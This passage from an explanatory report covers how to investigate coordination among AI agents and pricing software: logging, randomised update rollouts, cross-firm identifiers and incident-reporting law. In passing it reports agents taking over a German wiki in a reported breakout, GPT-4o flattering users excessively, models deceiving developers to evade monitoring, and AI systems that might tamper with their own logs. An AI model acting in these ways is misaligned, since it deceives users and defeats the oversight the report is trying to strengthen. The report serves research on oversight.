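A companion paper by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, looks at whether the retailers' coordination survived. Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles. Retailers undercut one another until the price is close to the wholesale cost, and then they all raise it sharply within days. The first to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, so each would prefer to wait. When retailers can all see one another's prices, the first knows that the others will notice its increase quickly, and it doesn't have to wait long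 for them to follow.

After the settlement, the sharp price increases continued with little delay. In the paper's model, this is because the other four retailers could still see Coles's prices, so Coles could raise its price first and rely on them to follow.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a network that maintained an outcome after someone closed a channel. But the closure was only partial, and the platform's staff reopened one side of the channel by collecting the prices themselves. In the model, the price rises also follow from each retailer pursuing its own profit, so the case is as hard to classify as tit-for-tat pricing.

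A harder obstacle, based on the model, would be for two retailers to leave the platform and no longer easily see each other's prices. Neither could then raise prices first and count on the other to follow quickly, so the sharp increases should stop if going first is costly enough. If the retailers found another way to coordinate the increases, such as raising prices on the same weekday every fortnight, that would be much better evidence that they were jointly defending the outcome.

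### Limits on rental pricing software

New rules on rental pricing software in the United States also close a channel between competitors. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that regulators should target features such as the data a pricing program uses, instead of treating programs like human conspirators. RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice takes a similar approach with its limits on private data. San Francisco and Philadelphia had already banned such software in 2024.

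Any effect on rents is hard to see so soon. A court approved the settlement only in May 2026, and many tenants were still on older leases in December. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to rents, but their data end in 2019, so the estimate can only suggest how much the rules might lower rents. Chen notes a lack of comprehensive studies of how pricing algorithms work in practice.

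Comparing landlords that use the software with landlords that don't is subject to spillovers, because the two groups compete for the same tenants. If a ban lowers users' rents by $25 and competition then lowers non-users' rents by $5, the comparison shows an effect of only $20. Comparing whole cities would help, but RealPage's settlement also changed the software in cities without a ban, so the most useful period for studying the city bans is before that change.

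Vacancy rates would help to interpret any change in rents. If the software had let landlords coordinate and the new rules ended that, rents and vacancies should both fall. If it had mainly helped each landlord follow demand, rents should respond more slowly to booms and slumps, with no lasting fall on average. If rents fall and then climb back, something has compensated for the new rules, most likely people rather than the software. A vendor may have redesigned its product around public data, or managers may remember what their buildings used to earn.

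In the petrol case, prices went up after regulators cut off one company's information, so a rule that binds only some landlords or vendors could raise rents even if nobody tries to get around it.

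## What would have to be recorded to draw firmer conclusions?

Researchers can learn little from an outage or a new rule unless someone recorded what the agents could see and do at the time. The firms that build and run agents could record most of this, but they may delete the records after a few weeks, keep them private, or store them in a form that can't be matched with other firms' records.

### Six things to log

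| Record | What it should include | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could see | All the text and data the model received before each action, with times | Copying, which requires exposure |
| Model and version | The exact version, its settings and the date of every update | Shared training |
| Operator and instructions | Who runs the agent, its standing instructions and scripts, and every later human command | Human direction |
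| Messages | Sender, recipient, content and time, including private channels | Whether agents planned together or only acted alike |
| Actions | What the agent did, including failed attempts, with costs and earnings in markets | Whether agents carried out their plans, and whether self-interest is enough to explain what they did |
| Restarts and outages | Start, end, cause, agents affected and any human repair | Whether the agents restored an outcome or people did |

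Suppose again that a moderator bans 14 agents from a forum and they all move to the same new one. If neither their instructions nor their messages mention the new forum, but each newcomer had loaded a page showing that another agent had already moved, they are more likely to have copied one another than to have followed a plan. Shared training may be enough to explain the move if isolated copies of the model, given the same instructions, also pick that forum.

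In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) drew up a similar list for investigating harm involving agents. They would add the model's written reasoning and the state of its tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. They also want developers to log what changed in each new version, including the training data and the surrounding software.

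With these records, an investigator could rerun an agent from the moment before it acted and change one thing. If the agent moves to the new forum in 80 of 100 reruns when its input includes a teammate's suggestion, and in 20 of 100 when the investigator deletes the suggestion, then the suggestion clearly affected whether it moved. But a rerun covers only one agent's next step. If a different step would have changed how the other agents responded, the investigator has to rerun them too.

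Reruns also require the original model. In the July case, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn access to it, even for its own researchers.

Fuller records could provide evidence that a network is harmless, as well as evidence that it is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a harmless reason for it. It adds that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly found benign explanations.

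Firms should also keep logs from a random sample of agents that did nothing unusual, a comparison that the July investigators largely lacked.

### Releasing updates in random order

Even good logs can omit a common cause that nobody thought to record. Firms often release software updates to some users before others, and they could address this problem by randomizing the order, which would make each release a small experiment.

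Suppose a vendor plans an update that stops its pricing program from reading rivals' prices. The vendor has clients in ten towns far apart, and it updates five towns chosen at random, then the rest a month later. There are 252 ways to choose five towns from ten, so if the update has no effect, the chance that the five early towns show the five largest price falls is 1 in 252, or 0.4 percent. This calculation needs no assumption about how prices would otherwise have moved.

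The month between the two releases could also provide evidence of joint steering. If prices in the early towns fall and then recover while the program still can't read rivals' prices and the logs record no human changes, the programs may have found another way to keep prices high. But each may instead have learned separately that higher prices are more profitable, so the vendor would still need to check what the programs were responding to.

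Randomising whole towns limits the problem of spillovers between sellers. The vendor could also measure those spillovers by updating a quarter of the sellers in some towns and three-quarters in others. Sellers still on the old version would face mostly old-version rivals in one set of towns and mostly updated rivals in the other. If the vendor chose both the towns and the sellers at random, a consistent difference between the old-version sellers in the two sets of towns would show how much they respond to rivals.

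Testing whether changes cause a problem in combination takes more groups of agents than testing a single change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. With two changes, a developer can randomly assign agents to four groups that get neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. If only the agents with both changes misbehave, the combination is responsible.

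A firm can do this alone only with its own agents. If four sellers each use a different vendor, one vendor can randomise its own updates and watch the public prices, but it can't see what the other programs received or whether their engineers intervened. Another vendor might also release an update in the same week. The vendors would have to coordinate their timetables and pool their logs, but exchanging this information could itself help competitors coordinate prices. A neutral body could hold the logs and randomise the updates instead. A sales platform could also run some experiments without the vendors, for instance by hiding rivals' prices in randomly chosen product categories.

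### Who holds the records now?

The wiki's moderator deleted almost all the agents' pages, usually about fifteen days after they were created. The record survived because the wiki's operator helped four researchers recover every edit from the server logs. De Marzo and colleagues warn that the next episode may leave nothing to analyse.

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers came across the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. The researchers had to infer who ran the agents. About half of the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter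 that OpenAI officials had already known about it for weeks.

Volunteers then looked for more sites. Axios reported that one of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Searching this way finds agents that resemble the ones already known, so the growing collection may make agents seem more alike than they are.

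Some of the evidence turned up by accident. Nolan describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that had logged agents' queries for FBI crime data. Such a log can show that agents were active, but it lacks their instructions and most of what they had seen.

### Access for outside investigators

OpenAI holds the July records and set the terms of Wijk and colleagues' access to them. It specified the dates and seven questions, and excluded earlier incidents from training. It first allowed the investigators two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared more transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

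Critics complained that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the scope, can remove material and decides whether to invite anyone next time. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the last point. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The restrictions matter most for questions about causes, such as whether training led the agents to cooperate.

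METR had called for much wider access before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model behaves. Logs of deployed agents cannot replace this experiment, because it would change the shared training. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

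Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This pilot assessment covered agents used inside each company, but an outside investigator with similar access could also trace how one company's agents affect another's.

All this depends on companies agreeing to take part. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Outsiders can sometimes find an episode themselves, as they did with the wiki a few weeks later, but they needed a public site and a helpful operator. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

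### Identifying agents across firms

Investigators also need to know which actions belong to the same agent, and they couldn't reliably tell this from the usernames on the wikis. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures that would help: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a particular chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. Identifying each instance matters because copies of one model can have different instructions and memories. Identifiers could also link an agent's activity across different websites and link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the digital tokens that now give software access to accounts can't make either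 link.

An agent that isn't supposed to be on a website is unlikely to identify itself there, so the operator's software would have to attach the identifier to every outgoing request. Websites could refuse agents without one, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that this is harder for services that also deal with people and ordinary programs.

Identifiers would also help to join logs from different firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that even if each firm logs its own agents perfectly, nobody may be able to reconstruct an exchange between agents from different firms. They propose shared identities and a common log in which any later alteration can be detected. Each firm would cryptographically sign its part, which would commit the firm to the record's accuracy but wouldn't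 prove that the record is true.

For example, firm A's log might show that its agent sent a price at 10:00:03, while firm B's log shows that its agent received the same price from an unknown agent at 10:00:05. With a common message number and synchronised clocks, an investigator could establish that both entries record the same message and check what B's agent did next. Without them, the investigator would struggle to tell apart several agents sending similar prices.

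### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and firms must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The listed uses don't include setting ordinary retail prices or posting on websites, so the logging rules won't cover many of the networks that outsiders want to study.

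Since August 2025, the Act has also separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that, under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But the Act defines serious incidents by their harm, such as death or damage to property, so providers may not have to report agents trading test answers on a wiki.

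California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. California counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both laws mainly require safety plans and incident reports, so a firm could comply without keeping the logs needed to study a network.

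After the wiki case became public, Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, had asked whether it proved the need for mandatory requirements. OpenAI promised its own framework for disclosing similar events.

### Privacy, secrets, cost and tampering

Complete logs can contain users' private messages, purchases and locations. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting incident reports and keeping fuller records for investigators, with a limited default storage period that firms can extend. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and up to two years after a violation of its rules. Thirty days would have been too short for the wiki case, which the researchers found about two months after the activity stopped.

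Identifiers also carry risks, because attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues warn that measures to make agents more visible could concentrate power, which is a reason not to give one company or agency all the logs. Firms can sometimes share patterns without sharing the underlying data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection together without exchanging customer data. But finding a known pattern of fraud is easier than reconstructing why agents acted together, so investigators would probably still need the original records for serious cases.

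Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Confidential access lets investigators see more, but other researchers then can't check the evidence.

Analysis can cost more than storage. Model use in the July investigation cost $400,000, or about $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts, though that total also covered experiments. Firms could save money by keeping only a sample of logs, but they should sample whole groups of agents. Keeping the logs of a random 10 percent of agents would capture both sides of only about 1 percent of exchanges between agents, while keeping every log from 10 percent of separate markets would capture both sides of every exchange within those markets.

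The agents under observation may also be able to affect the records. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. Agents should have no way to edit or delete their own logs, and investigators should compare those logs with records from systems outside the agents' control. Even if the logs are secure, agents that expect someone to read their messages may write them differently. Reid and colleagues recommend that developers keep monitoring scores out of training to avoid rewarding agents for looking harmless to the monitor.
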